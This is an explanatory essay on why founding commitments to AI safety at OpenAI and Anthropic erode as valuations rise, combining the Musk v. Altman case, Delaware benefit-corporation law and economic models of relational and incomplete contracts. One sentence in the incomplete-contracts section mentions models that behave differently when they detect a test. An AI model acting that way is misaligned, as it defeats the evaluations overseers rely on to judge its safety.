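# Why informal founding commitments to AI safety erode as commercial stakes rise

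## What founding commitments are and how they change

A founding commitment is an understanding among a company's founders, early staff and funders about what the company is for and what it will not do. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known independent developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), both began with one. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, started in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its founders had agreed that "safety should be a first-class requirement", according to the federal court order in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which co-founder Elon Musk accused the others of abandoning the nonprofit. Seven OpenAI employees later left to start Anthropic, which makes Claude, as a company that would put safety more clearly first.

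Both companies have since become very valuable. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. By May 2026 the company was valued at $852 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day on the stock market that November, Huamani reported in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

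Erosion is the weakening of a founding commitment by breach, by reinterpretation, or by revision without the consent of those who relied on it. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use a related term, "amoral drift", for the tendency of public companies to shed social commitments under market pressure. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, extends the idea to AI companies that have not yet listed their shares.

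### Who makes the promise and who relies on it

Founders make the commitment first to each other. Early staff rely on it when they accept lower pay than a rival would offer, or take a job they would otherwise refuse. Donors rely on it when they give money they cannot get back. Investors may accept unusual terms because of it. OpenAI's website, for example, advised them to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation". The public also relies on it, without being a party to it, to the extent that lawmakers hold off on regulating companies that have promised to regulate themselves.

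These interests shift as the company grows. Staff who joined for the mission come to hold shares. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified at the Musk trial that his stake was worth about $30 billion. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls such people "superstakeholders" and argues that they push AI companies toward profit more than ordinary shareholders do. If so, some of the people best placed to object when a commitment weakens are also among those who gain most from its weakening.

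### Commitments ranked by enforceability

Commitments differ in what anyone can do about a broken one. From the weakest to the strongest:

1. An unwritten understanding. Musk testified that no contract governed his gifts to OpenAI, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026). He had relied on his understanding of the mission and a reading of the corporate charter. Courts can sometimes infer a contract from conduct, but Musk gave up that claim before trial in favor of another.
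2. A published charter. The OpenAI Charter is a statement of principles that includes broadly distributed benefits and long-term safety. Outsiders can quote it back at the company, but publication alone gives them no right to sue.
3. A company policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, ties specific safeguards to specific levels of model capability. That makes a lapse easier to spot, but the company can amend the policy, and has.
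4. A clause in the certificate of incorporation, the legal document that creates a company (lawyers call this a charter as well). Anthropic's commits it to "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Changing the clause takes a formal amendment, and some shareholders can sue over it.
5. A duty that a state attorney general can enforce. OpenAI's nonprofit holds its assets for a charitable purpose, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware can go to court if its directors divert them.

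A promise can be weak even when its legal form is strong. OpenAI's original certificate said that it would seek to open source its technology "for the public benefit when applicable". The corporate-law scholar Roberto Tallarita, writing about Musk's suit, says that the board decides when it is applicable.

### Three kinds of change

A company breaches a commitment when it does what the commitment rules out without changing the wording. For example, a laboratory would be in breach if it promised to test every model before release and then released one untested.

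Reinterpretation changes what a commitment means without changing its wording. In February 2026 OpenAI signed a contract with the US Department of War after Anthropic's negotiations with the department had collapsed over mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI maintains that its contract has stronger guardrails than the one Anthropic was negotiating. The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* (2026) points out that the OpenAI Charter easily accommodates the decision. "Broadly distributed benefits" could cover military and government users as well as civilians, and a "cooperative orientation" could favor working with the state. The Charter's wording is loose enough that someone could have used it to defend either signing or refusing.

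In an agreed revision, the wording of a commitment changes and the people who relied on it accept the change. Whether a change is an agreed revision or erosion depends on whose consent it needed and whether the company asked for that consent.

This is stricter than the law. A board may have full legal power to rewrite a policy that drew half its staff to the company, but if it does so without asking them, the commitment has still eroded. Telling people about a change is also different from asking them. Before OpenAI opened its for-profit arm in 2019, its chief executive, Sam Altman, sent Musk a draft term sheet and later a draft announcement, and Musk replied to neither. His silence may not have meant assent, since the court found no evidence that Altman had told him the specifics of the cap on profits, or that substantially all of the nonprofit's intellectual property would move to the new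 entity.

The test is hardest to apply to the public, since nobody can ask the public directly. An attorney general can represent the public in matters involving a charity, but usually no one can do so for a company policy or a published statement of principles.

A changed commitment may instead reflect learning. OpenAI's founders did not know in 2015 what their project would cost. By 2017, according to the court order, they were worried that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across most valuable work) would need far more capital than donations could supply. A laboratory that kept its original form and could not afford the computers would have had little influence over how anyone built the technology. OpenAI also denies that it ever promised to remain a nonprofit forever. Tallarita, who is no defender of the company, concedes that no contract can settle in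 advance whom to appoint as chief executive or how to balance business against social needs, and that a firm with too many fixed constraints cannot compete at the frontier.

Learning something new is a good reason to want to revise a commitment, but founders should still ask the people who relied on it, because they can share the new facts with them. New knowledge about AI should sometimes call for tighter commitments and sometimes for looser ones, so a long run of changes that all loosen commitments as the company's value rises is harder to explain by learning alone.

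### The nonprofit and its enforcers

A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to the people who control it, a rule known as the non-distribution constraint. It has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to its charitable purposes, so nobody has a financial reason to watch them.

State attorneys general have traditionally enforced charitable trusts. In California no one else could do so until 1964, when the state's supreme court extended the right to trustees and others with a "special interest". In 2005 an appeals court let a donor sue over the terms of a professorship endowed at UCLA. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers drew on both cases in *Musk v. Altman* after a hearing in January 2026. OpenAI had argued that a donor could not enforce the trust, and that Musk had given up any remaining connection by donating through intermediary funds. The judge held that Musk could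 sue and sent the case to trial.

After three weeks of testimony, the jury in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI took two hours to find that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing, and the judge adopted the finding. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Such a deadline is especially awkward for founding commitments when a company changes in small steps, because a donor may have no case after the first step and may be too late to sue by the time the pattern is clear.

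That leaves enforcement mainly to attorneys general. According to Understanding AI's *There may only be two people who can stop OpenAI's for-profit pivot*, those of California and Delaware "almost certainly" had standing to challenge OpenAI's restructuring. But a contributor to ProMarket's *Does Elon Musk's Lawsuit Against OpenAI Have Merit* (2024) called attorneys general "notoriously underresourced" and doubted that even a worried one would take on the cost and political fallout of a challenge.

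In October 2025 the two attorneys general stepped in and let the restructuring proceed on conditions. OpenAI's nonprofit must give them 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the for-profit company, a change to that company's mission, or a material cut in the nonprofit's right to appoint the directors. The for-profit company must also report publicly every year on its progress toward the mission. The Grunin Center observes that the terms don't specify which metrics the reports must contain or set any outside benchmark. The notice requirement also doesn't give the attorneys general a veto, and what they can do in those 21 days depends on existing state law. The Grunin Center suspects that OpenAI drew this much scrutiny because of its size and visibility, so a smaller company drifting from its mission might face none.

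### The public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. It can pay shareholders dividends without limit. Anthropic is a Delaware PBC, and OpenAI's business arm has been one since the 2025 restructuring.

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, in force since 2013, requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific benefit named in its certificate of incorporation, but it sets no weights for them. At least every two years, the company must give its shareholders a statement of its objectives, the standards its board has chosen, and its success in meeting them. The company need not make the statement public unless its certificate or bylaws require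 it.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and only if they hold enough stock. In an unlisted company, the plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the shares, alone or together, which for OpenAI at $852 billion is roughly $17 billion worth. In a listed company, the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's first-day value, 2% would come to $35 billion, so the threshold is $2 million, or about one part in 875,000 of the company. Going public therefore lets many more investors sue, but they still have a financial reason not to, because a shareholder who sues the board for neglecting safety in favor of profit is asking the court to make their own shares less valuable.

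Under the statute, a person's interest in the public benefit does not give directors any duty to that person. Someone harmed by an unsafe AI system therefore could not sue the directors for failing to balance the public benefit against other interests, though they might have other claims against its maker.

The law also deems directors to have met their duties to the company and its shareholders if a balancing decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict of interest. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes this safe harbor as a statutory version of the business judgment rule, under which courts decline to second-guess careful and unconflicted business decisions.

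*Drakes Landing*, decided on July 29, 2026, is the first written Delaware ruling on the duties of directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC). MPower Financing, a PBC short of cash, had taken money from two existing lenders on terms that would raise their combined holding from about 25% of its stock to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued. Under a 1986 precedent called *Revlon*, directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price for its shareholders. The court held that this rule cannot bind PBC directors, who have other interests to weigh, and dismissed the suit under the safe harbor for PBC directors. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026) that the plaintiffs had mainly attacked the committee's search for a better offer and had not challenged its balancing of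 interests as a whole.

The form's first real test came thirteen years after Delaware created it, in a dispute about money in which the mission clause helped directors fend off investors. A board that wants to keep its word could use the clause to turn down a high bid from a buyer it distrusts, but a board that wants to break its word gets much the same deference. The law professor Michael Dorff calls the statutes "good reinforcement tools but not good enforcement tools". Joo (2025) quotes and accepts this view in *Can Entity Law Cure Corporate Social Irresponsibility*, but is less optimistic than Dorff. *A Strong First Step* (2025) agrees that the balancing duty will be hard to enforce, but expresses some hope that redefining directors' job in law will change how they behave.

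Companies could write stronger terms for themselves, but most have not. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024) compares the charters of 340 ordinary corporations with those of all nineteen PBCs that had traded publicly by the end of 2023, excluding shell companies formed to make acquisitions. By default, a PBC can become an ordinary company again through a simple charter amendment. Only four of the nineteen required a supermajority vote for that change, although thirteen of the other fifteen used supermajority rules to protect other parts of their charters. None made it easier for shareholders to sue over the mission.

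Dammann resists the conclusion that the form is greenwashing. Sixteen of the nineteen companies used at least one of three devices: the supermajority rule, a class of shares with extra votes (which usually keeps founders in control), or certification by the nonprofit B Lab. Companies whose lawyers had more experience with listed PBCs also wrote stronger charters, which suggests that practice may improve. But certification is based on past conduct, and extra votes protect the mission only while the founders who hold them still believe in it. If a founder stops believing in the mission, only the supermajority rule offers much protection, and only if that founder lacks the votes to meet it.

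The record also comes from companies much smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, names the earlier listed PBCs: the eyewear seller Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems, which went public as an ordinary company in 2013 and converted in 2021. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". No listed PBC before Anthropic had faced that question with anything close to a trillion dollars at stake.

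## When an unwritten promise enforces itself

People keep many promises that no court would enforce. In 1963 the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay reported that American firms routinely bought and sold on order forms whose printed terms contradicted each other, and nobody tried to reconcile them. "One doesn't run to lawyers if he wants to stay in business," a purchasing agent told him. *Relational Incentive Contracts* (Malcomson, 2010) opens with Macaulay's findings and surveys the theory that economists later built to explain such behavior.

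Economists call these understandings relational contracts. No court enforces them, and each side keeps them because it values the future relationship. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) explains that a court needs terms that the parties specified in advance and that an outsider can check afterward, whereas a relational contract can depend on things that only the parties can see or that would have been impractical to spell out. The parties can also adapt it as they learn. "Put safety first" is a promise of this sort, but such a promise lasts only as long as neither side would gain by breaking it.

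A relational contract can be long, detailed and written down. Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, avoids the words "formal" and "informal" because courts could not enforce many highly detailed written agreements. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a detailed document, but it works much like an unwritten promise for a researcher who joined because of it.

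### The condition for keeping a promise

A hypothetical AI laboratory has promised its researchers to let an outside team test every model before release. A rival is about to launch, and skipping the tests would earn the laboratory an extra $5 million this year. This one-off gain is the temptation, T. If the laboratory skips them, its researchers stop trusting it. Some leave and others want more pay to stay, which costs the laboratory $1 million a year from next year on. That yearly loss is the relationship value, R.

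The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a party gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. A loss of R next year counts as δR today, the same loss a year later counts as δ²R, and so on. Over an endless future the losses add up to

R × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = R × δ/(1 − δ)

and the laboratory keeps its promise if the temptation is no larger than that sum:

T ≤ R × δ/(1 − δ)

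When δ is 0.9, the multiplier δ/(1 − δ) is 9. Skipping the tests would gain the laboratory $5 million now but lose it $9 million in future value, so it runs them.

The discount factor, δ, reflects both impatience and the chance that the relationship will end for unrelated reasons, because Baker and colleagues allow for parties who "die together at a random date". At an interest rate of 5%, a 5.5% chance each year of such an ending gives a δ of 0.9.

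Baker and colleagues derive a condition of the same form in a fuller model. A supplier makes a good, and a buyer promises a bonus for quality that both can see but no court could measure. If one party breaks the deal, the other never makes an informal deal with it again, and both fall back on the best arrangement they can manage without trust. The bonus scheme survives only if the temptation to break it is at most 1/r times the yearly gain over that fallback, where r is the interest rate. The multiplier 1/r equals δ/(1 − δ) when δ is 1/(1 + r).

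Their inequality adds the two parties' temptations together, because one party can pay the other to keep the promise. Malcomson shows that in such models, if the parties are risk-neutral, only the total future gain matters, not how they split it. Founding commitments seldom allow such payments. A donor who has already given, or a member of the public, has no practical way to pay a founder for restraint. Each party that could break the commitment therefore needs enough reason of its own to keep it.

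Malcomson also cites the economist Jonathan Levin's 2003 proof that, in an unchanging environment, the parties can do no better than an agreement with the same terms every period. A company whose value is multiplying is in a changing environment, so the strongest promise it can sustain may change from year to year.

### What higher stakes do

Suppose the laboratory grows until skipping the tests would earn it $500 million instead of $5 million. Whether it still keeps its promise depends on what else has changed. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

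| Situation | T | R | δ | Future loss from breach | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small laboratory | 5 | 1 | 0.9 | 9 | Holds |
| T and R both grow a hundredfold | 500 | 100 | 0.9 | 900 | Holds |
| T grows a hundredfold, R only tenfold | 500 | 10 | 0.9 | 90 | Fails |
| T and R both grow a hundredfold, δ falls | 500 | 100 | 0.8 | 400 | Fails |

Higher stakes alone don't break the promise, because a larger company may also have more to lose. Their effect depends on the ratio of T to R. When T is five times R, the promise holds at any δ above five-sixths, or about 0.83, whether the sums are in thousands or billions.

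R falls behind when the people who relied on the promise become easy to replace. A donor of a few tens of millions can cripple a young laboratory by walking away, but hardly matters to a company worth hundreds of billions. A dozen researchers may be most of the talent at a start-up, while a famous company can choose from many applicants. Malcomson argues more generally that the fear of losing a customer restrains a supplier only if competition has not already driven the profit from that customer to zero. That profit can survive if other firms are wary of anyone whose earlier relationships ended for no good reason. Similarly, the risk of gaining a reputation for breaking promises could keep R high for an AI company even if it could replace every employee.

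A good enough alternative can rule out informal promises altogether. Gibbons (2021), in *Deals That Start When You Sign Them*, recalls a model that he, Baker and Murphy published in 1994, in which a firm can pay its workers by a court-enforceable formula, a discretionary bonus, or both. They found to their surprise that when the formula was imperfect but not terrible, the promise of even a small bonus could stop being credible, because a firm that broke its promise could hire someone new on the formula alone. An AI company with valuable stock is in a similar position, because it can use the stock to attract engineers who never asked about the mission.

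Legally enforceable terms can also help sustain an informal promise. In one of Malcomson's variants, the pay formula already gives the supplier a reason to deliver decent quality, so it gains less by cheating. Legal terms strengthen trust, rather than replace it, if they reduce the temptation to cheat by more than they soften the consequences of a breach. Baker and colleagues' main result is that asset ownership, which determines who decides matters the agreement doesn't cover, also changes this temptation.

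A stock market listing or a sale of the company can raise T for a single year without changing R. If a listing raises the small laboratory's temptation from $5 million to $12 million, the promise fails that year because the future loss is still $9 million. In Baker and colleagues' model, a deal enforces itself only if both sides would honor it at every possible outcome, including in the most tempting year. When a supplier can also sell elsewhere and the outside price varies enough, no informal deal between separate firms survives.

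A race between companies lowers δ. At an interest rate of 5%, δ falls from 0.9 to 0.8 if the yearly chance that the relationship ends rises from 5.5% to 16%. A laboratory that expects a rival to overtake it within a few years, or expects a breakthrough to decide the race, has little reason to worry about what its researchers will think of it in ten years. A race may also make being first worth more, which would raise T.

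A known end date weakens the promise more than an uncertain one. Suppose everyone expects the promise to lapse on a fixed date, such as the day the company goes public. Seven years before that date, the small laboratory would lose only $4.7 million over the remaining years by breaking the promise, less than the $5 million it would gain, so it breaks the promise then. But if everyone can foresee this, the promise effectively ends seven years early, and the same calculation applies to the seven years before that, and so on back to the present, so the promise doesn't hold even now.

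### Booms, growth and decline

Expected growth makes a promise easier to keep. If R grows 5% a year, a breach today costs 1.05R next year, 1.05²R the year after, and so on. The multiplier becomes 1.05δ/(1 − 1.05δ), which at a δ of 0.9 is about 17 instead of 9. If R shrinks 10% a year, the multiplier is only about 4.3. At these rates and the same δ, a laboratory with an R of $1 million that faces a $5 million temptation today would keep its promise if it were growing and break it if it were shrinking.

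Growth can even make the promise enforce itself for the laboratory caught in a race. At a δ of 0.8, growth of 5% a year raises the multiplier from 4 to 5.25, so a breach costs $525 million against a gain of $500 million. It is harder for growth to make up for replaceable staff. With an R of only $10 million and a δ of 0.9, R would have to grow by about 9% a year forever. If it grew by more than 11% a year forever, the total loss from a breach would be infinite and no gain could outweigh it. No company grows like that forever, so founders who trust their own promises on such grounds are assuming that a boom will last.

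A temporary boom has the opposite effect. Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, study cartels, whose members also have to keep promises without a court. In their simplest case, N firms with the same costs share a market at the monopoly price. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market, so it gains N − 1 times its usual profit. The others then price at cost forever, so nobody makes a profit again. Firms see current demand before setting prices, but it has no bearing on later demand. A boom therefore raises the reward for cheating without raising the expected punishment.

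The cartel survives high demand because its members lower their price just enough that undercutting no longer pays. Beyond a certain level of demand, the stronger the boom, the lower the price they can sustain. Cooperation disappears all at once only if the firms can charge either the monopoly price or cost, and nothing in between.

A founding commitment could shrink in the same way before it breaks. In the year of its listing, the small laboratory cannot resist a temptation of $12 million. It might still keep a weaker promise, such as testing only its most capable models, if skipping those tests would gain it no more than $9 million. A promise that could not be weakened would fail completely. The cartel's members have reason to accept the lower price because they all prefer it to a price war. A laboratory's staff may or may not accept a weaker promise, so the same financial pressure can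 lead to either an agreed revision or erosion.

In *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, Haltiwanger and Harrington model firms that foresee changes in demand. The gain from cheating is still greatest in a boom, but firms find it hardest to cooperate in a recession, because a price war would then cost them little future profit. At the same level of demand, prices are lower when demand is falling than when it is rising.

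For an AI company, a windfall that nobody expects to last therefore strains a commitment, while widely expected long-term growth supports it. The commitment may be most at risk when the company's valuation is high but insiders are starting to expect slower growth, because there is then a lot to gain now from breaking it and less to lose later. Outsiders can't tell from a rising share price which situation a company is in, because the price reflects expected profits, whereas R depends on what staff, donors and partners could withhold. The comparison with cartels is also imperfect, because cartel members all make the same promise to each other, whereas a founder's promise is mostly one-sided.

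### When breaking the promise pays every year

Skipping one round of tests pays once. Many of the changes that matter most to an AI company would pay every year. Removing a limit on investors' returns, or accepting a type of customer that the founders had ruled out, can bring in money for as long as the company exists. If G is this yearly gain, the condition becomes

T ≤ (R − G) × δ/(1 − δ)

For the small laboratory, a G of half a million dollars is enough to make the promise fail, because it cuts the future loss from breaking it from $9 million to $4.5 million. Once G is as large as R, no amount of patience can sustain the promise. If G is larger than R, patience makes breaking the promise more attractive, because a far-sighted founder gives more weight to the extra income in later years.

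This is consistent with the folk theorem, a well-known result in game theory that sufficiently patient parties can sustain any cooperation that leaves each of them better off than they would be without it. A founder for whom G is at least as large as R is no better off keeping the promise, so the theorem does not apply. Baker and colleagues give a related example of a firm that takes over a supplier. The firm can't credibly promise to keep paying exactly what the open market would have paid, because after cheating it could return to the market and lose nothing.

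A longer time horizon does not prevent this kind of breach. Founders whose interests have permanently changed will keep the promise only if the law, someone else's control over the company, or their own attachment to the mission stops them from breaking it. In 2017, OpenAI's founders worried that donations could never pay for enough computing power. In these terms, they worried that G had become very large.

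### Credibility and clarity

The condition assumes that everyone knows what the promise requires. In 2002 the economist Oliver Williamson told Gibbons that he was interested in "deals that start when you sign them". Gibbons first took this to mean deals with a formal part that the parties sign and an informal part that then plays out as they had foreseen. He later thought it also described deals whose parties have to work out what they agreed to as events unfold. Founding a company is often a deal of this second kind.

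Gibbons distinguishes the credibility of a promise ("Should I believe the promise you are making me?") from its clarity ("Do we have a shared understanding of the promise you are making me?"). Economists have made a lot of progress on credibility, but their models mostly assume clarity, because the parties in them know from the start what each will do in every situation. In *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, Gibbons and Henderson (2011) argue that a party might in principle become credible instantly, while clarity may take time to develop. A founder could win people's trust in an afternoon by giving up a large stake, but those people might still disagree about what the founder had promised.

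Gibbons illustrates the difficulty with a psychology experiment in which children see a cow, a tuft of grass and a chicken and are asked which two belong together. A child can pair the cow with the grass, because cows eat grass, or with the chicken, because both are animals. Two people who have agreed only on what to do about the cow may disagree about the grass without knowing it. Similarly, the founders of an AI laboratory might agree never to build weapons and always to help make software safer. If a defense ministry asks them years later to find security flaws in its systems, one founder might class the request with weapons and another with safety, both sincerely believing they are keeping the promise.

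Lack of clarity also makes a promise less credible. Malcomson's model includes a chance that the buyer does not check the quality of what the supplier delivers, in which case the relationship continues as if nothing had happened. A vague promise has a similar effect. If ρ is the probability that the people who relied on the promise recognize a breach and react to it, the condition becomes

T ≤ ρ × R × δ/(1 − δ)

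For the small laboratory's promise to hold, ρ has to be at least five-ninths. If there is only an even chance that the researchers would regard the missing tests as a breach, the expected loss is $4.5 million, which is too small to enforce the promise.

This is why a company with a vague mission is tempted to reinterpret it. A company that announces it will no longer test its models suffers the full loss of trust that comes with breaking a promise. If it instead decides that a "preview" is not a release, it gets much of the same benefit and may lose very little trust. When the wording is as loose as the OpenAI Charter's, an employee who objects has little specific text to cite.

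Clearer wording is only a partial solution. Gibbons thinks the parties often can't be clear at the start of a relationship, and that a promise simple enough to be fully clear might be simple enough to put in a formal contract. Founders who want a promise to cover situations they can't foresee have to leave some of it open. They can still build a shared understanding over time through examples and stories about how the company handled earlier cases. But Gibbons notes that people who have worked together for a long time may find that understanding hard to explain to newcomers, and may disagree among themselves when circumstances change. A fast-growing AI company has many newcomers, and its circumstances are changing too.

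### Where the model falls short

Meeting the condition makes it possible to keep a promise, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will. Rotemberg and Saloner's model always has a second stable outcome, in which every firm prices at cost because it expects the others to. Likewise, researchers who expect the laboratory to eventually skip the tests won't accept lower pay in exchange for its promise. The laboratory then has no trust to lose, so R is zero and it skips the tests. Two equally patient companies with the same opportunities could therefore behave differently just because people expect different things of them. Malcomson admits that it is hard to predict which outcome the parties will settle on. Economists usually assume that they find one that is good for both.

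For the same reason, it is difficult to tell afterward why a relationship broke down. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy its car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years, at Fisher's variable cost plus 17.6%. The arrangement worked well until 1924, when GM needed so many more bodies than expected that the markup was a burden, and Fisher was refusing to build a plant near GM's Buick factory in Flint. GM eventually took Fisher over. The economist Benjamin Klein argues that the investment GM wanted was too large for an informal understanding to support, but others dispute this. Malcomson points out that a plant in Flint would plausibly have cut delivery costs and left Fisher with fewer alternatives to GM, and both changes should have made the understanding easier to sustain. Fisher may instead have doubted that GM would keep honoring it. When a founding commitment fails as a company grows, it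 is similarly hard for outsiders to tell whether breaking it became worth more than the relationship or people stopped expecting each other to keep their word.

The basic model also leaves out conscience. Malcomson describes work by the economist Bentley MacLeod that adds a small personal reluctance to break an agreement. If M is the dollar value of that reluctance, a party keeps its promise when T is at most M plus the future loss. Suppose the small laboratory faces a temptation of $10 million and a future loss of $9 million, and its founders' reluctance to break their word is worth $2 million to them. The total of $11 million is just enough to keep the promise. If T and R then grow a hundredfold while M stays the same, the temptation is $1 billion against a total of $902 million, and the promise fails. Proportional growth is therefore not harmless for companies where the founders' sense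 of honor was making up for a relationship that was slightly too weak.

The model is harder to apply to founders who care about the mission itself, and not just about keeping their word. If they believe that a breach would harm the mission, M may grow with the stakes, because a more powerful AI system can do more damage. But concern for the mission adds to the temptation to break the promise if they believe the company has to stay at the frontier to influence how AI develops, so two equally sincere founders could make opposite choices.

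Real companies also gain and lose people, whereas the basic model assumes that the same parties stay together until the end. Rotemberg and Saloner concede that endless punishment is "not compelling" if the members of an industry change over time, and they allow for this by using lower discount factors in their examples. Suppose a tenth of the researchers who remember the laboratory's promise leave each year, and their replacements don't care about it. The loss from a breach then shrinks by 10% a year, the multiplier drops to 4.3, and the promise fails. For the promise to hold, the small laboratory must lose no more than about 7% of these researchers each year, unless it persuades newcomers to care about the promise too. Turnover among the people who made the promise also weakens it, because an executive who plans to leave in two years will bear only two years of the losses, which come to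 $1.7 million at a δ of 0.9.

Researchers who stay and acquire stock share the temptation to break the promise, so the rise in the company's value that increases T can also reduce R.

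## Who decides when the agreement is silent

A promise that is no longer self-enforcing can still survive if the people who decide would not gain from breaking it. No founding agreement covers every case, so much depends on who has the right to decide the cases it leaves out.

### Why no contract can define safe AI

A laboratory's founders would have to list everything its systems might one day be able to do, and what the company must do in each case, to turn "develop AI safely" into a complete contract. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) bases its theory on the assumption that people cannot describe all the relevant decisions in advance, but can describe them easily once events have narrowed the choice. In its simplest example, a publisher orders a certain number of copies of a book from a printer. If the book sells well and the contract doesn't mention a second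 printing, the owner of the press decides whether there will be one.

Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), describes a power plant that wants pure coal from the mine next door. Neither side knows which of coal's many possible impurities will matter. Ten years later, the one that matters turns out to be ash. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the mine may be within its rights to deliver it. "Safe" is as hard to define as "pure". A laboratory might promise to check whether its models could help someone build a biological weapon, then find years later that the pressing danger is models that behave differently when they detect a test.

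Making an agreement more detailed does not always help. American governments write elaborate contracts with private prison companies, covering food, hygiene, health care, education and other matters. In a 1997 paper that Hart recounts in the lecture, he and two co-authors argued that these contracts still leave out how guards use force and how well qualified they are. A company can therefore save money by hiring unqualified guards without breaching its contract. Similarly, an AI company could run every test on its list but give the work to fewer and less experienced people.

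### What ownership decides

Grossman and Hart distinguish specific rights, which a contract lists, from residual control rights, which are the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves open. They define ownership as holding the residual control rights. In a corporation, the shareholders hold these rights as a group and delegate them to the board.

An owner cannot make a binding promise to interfere only when it would help, because residual rights are the rights to make decisions that nobody could specify in advance. An investor who buys control of a laboratory and promises to leave safety to the founders has therefore made another unwritten promise, which will hold only as long as the investor has more to gain from keeping it than from breaking it.

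Control over assets also brings influence over the people who need them. In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990), the owner of an asset has only the right to keep others from using it. In the paper's example, a chef on a yacht could learn a new cuisine at a cost of $100. The only customer for it is a tycoon, who values it at $240. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon, expects a third of the $240, or $80, and doesn't learn. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef can replace the skipper and bargain with the tycoon alone. The chef then expects half, or $120, and learns.

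AI researchers who need a company's computers and models have a similar reason to develop the skills that whoever controls access wants. If control passes from founders who care about safety to investors who want products, ambitious researchers may drift toward product work without anyone ordering them to.

Hart and Moore also separate control of an asset from a claim on its profits. The two often go together, but a company can give votes to someone with no share in its profits, or sell a share in its profits without votes.

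### When investors need control

In 1992 Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton showed how the people who would make the most valuable use of control can lose it because they need outside money. Hart (2001) explains their model in *Financial Contracting*. An entrepreneur has an idea but no money, and an investor has money and wants only a financial return. The entrepreneur also enjoys private benefits that the investor does not share, such as the satisfaction of working on the project.

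For the founders of an AI laboratory, progress on the mission is such a benefit. Suppose a project would earn $100 million under their control and produce mission value they consider worth $60 million. Under investor control, it would earn $150 million and produce no mission value. The total value is $160 million under founder control and $150 million under investor control, but investors can recover their outlay only from the earnings. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

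| Cost of the project | Total value minus cost, founder control | Total value minus cost, investor control | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 70 | Founders keep control |
| 120 | 40 | 30 | Investors take control |
| 155 | 5 | −5 | Nobody finances the project |

If the project costs $80 million, the founders can repay the investors out of the $100 million and keep control. If it costs $120 million, they can't, so investors will fund it only if they get control, even though the project would be worth $10 million more under the founders. If it costs $155 million, the project would still be worthwhile under the founders, but investors couldn't recover their money under either arrangement.

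Once investors have control, the founders would like to buy it back. Putting the mission first would cost the investors $50 million and be worth $60 million to the founders, so a payment between those sums would leave both sides better off. But the founders don't have the money, which is why they needed investors, and they can't pay the investors with the value they themselves place on the mission.

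A donor could solve the problem by giving $20 million toward the $120 million project. Investors would then have to recover only $100 million, and the founders could keep control. When the gap is small, a modest donation can therefore protect a lot of mission value.

The founders of an AI company are most at risk of losing control when the cost of staying at the frontier grows faster than the money the company can earn while keeping its promises. If costs and earnings both grow tenfold, the founders' position is unchanged. But if the $80 million project comes to cost $800 million and the company can earn only $500 million under founder control, the founders need $300 million in gifts or must give up control. OpenAI's founders worried about a gap of this kind in 2017.

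Founder control does not always serve the mission. Hart's private benefits also include the power to give jobs to incompetent relatives and to divert the project's money into the founder's other businesses. The model leaves out harm to outsiders, so the arrangement that is worth most to founders and investors together may still be bad for the public.

### Control that shifts with events

Founders and investors can also agree to make control depend on an event that a court could verify. In the $120 million project, suppose the event has a 60% chance of happening, and the founders get control if it happens and the investors if it doesn't. Expected earnings are then 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 150 = $120 million, just enough to repay the investors, and the founders can expect $36 million of mission value. The total of $156 million is more than the $150 million from full investor control.

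Aghion and Bolton show that investors should have control when pursuing profit would do little harm to the founder's private benefits, and that founders should have it when the harm would be large. Hart gives the example of deciding whether to close a project that gives its founder $100 of private benefit. The investor should decide if closing it would save $200, but the founder should decide if it would save only $80. A later comment with the same title as their paper, *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, shows that Aghion and Bolton's result needs an additional condition.

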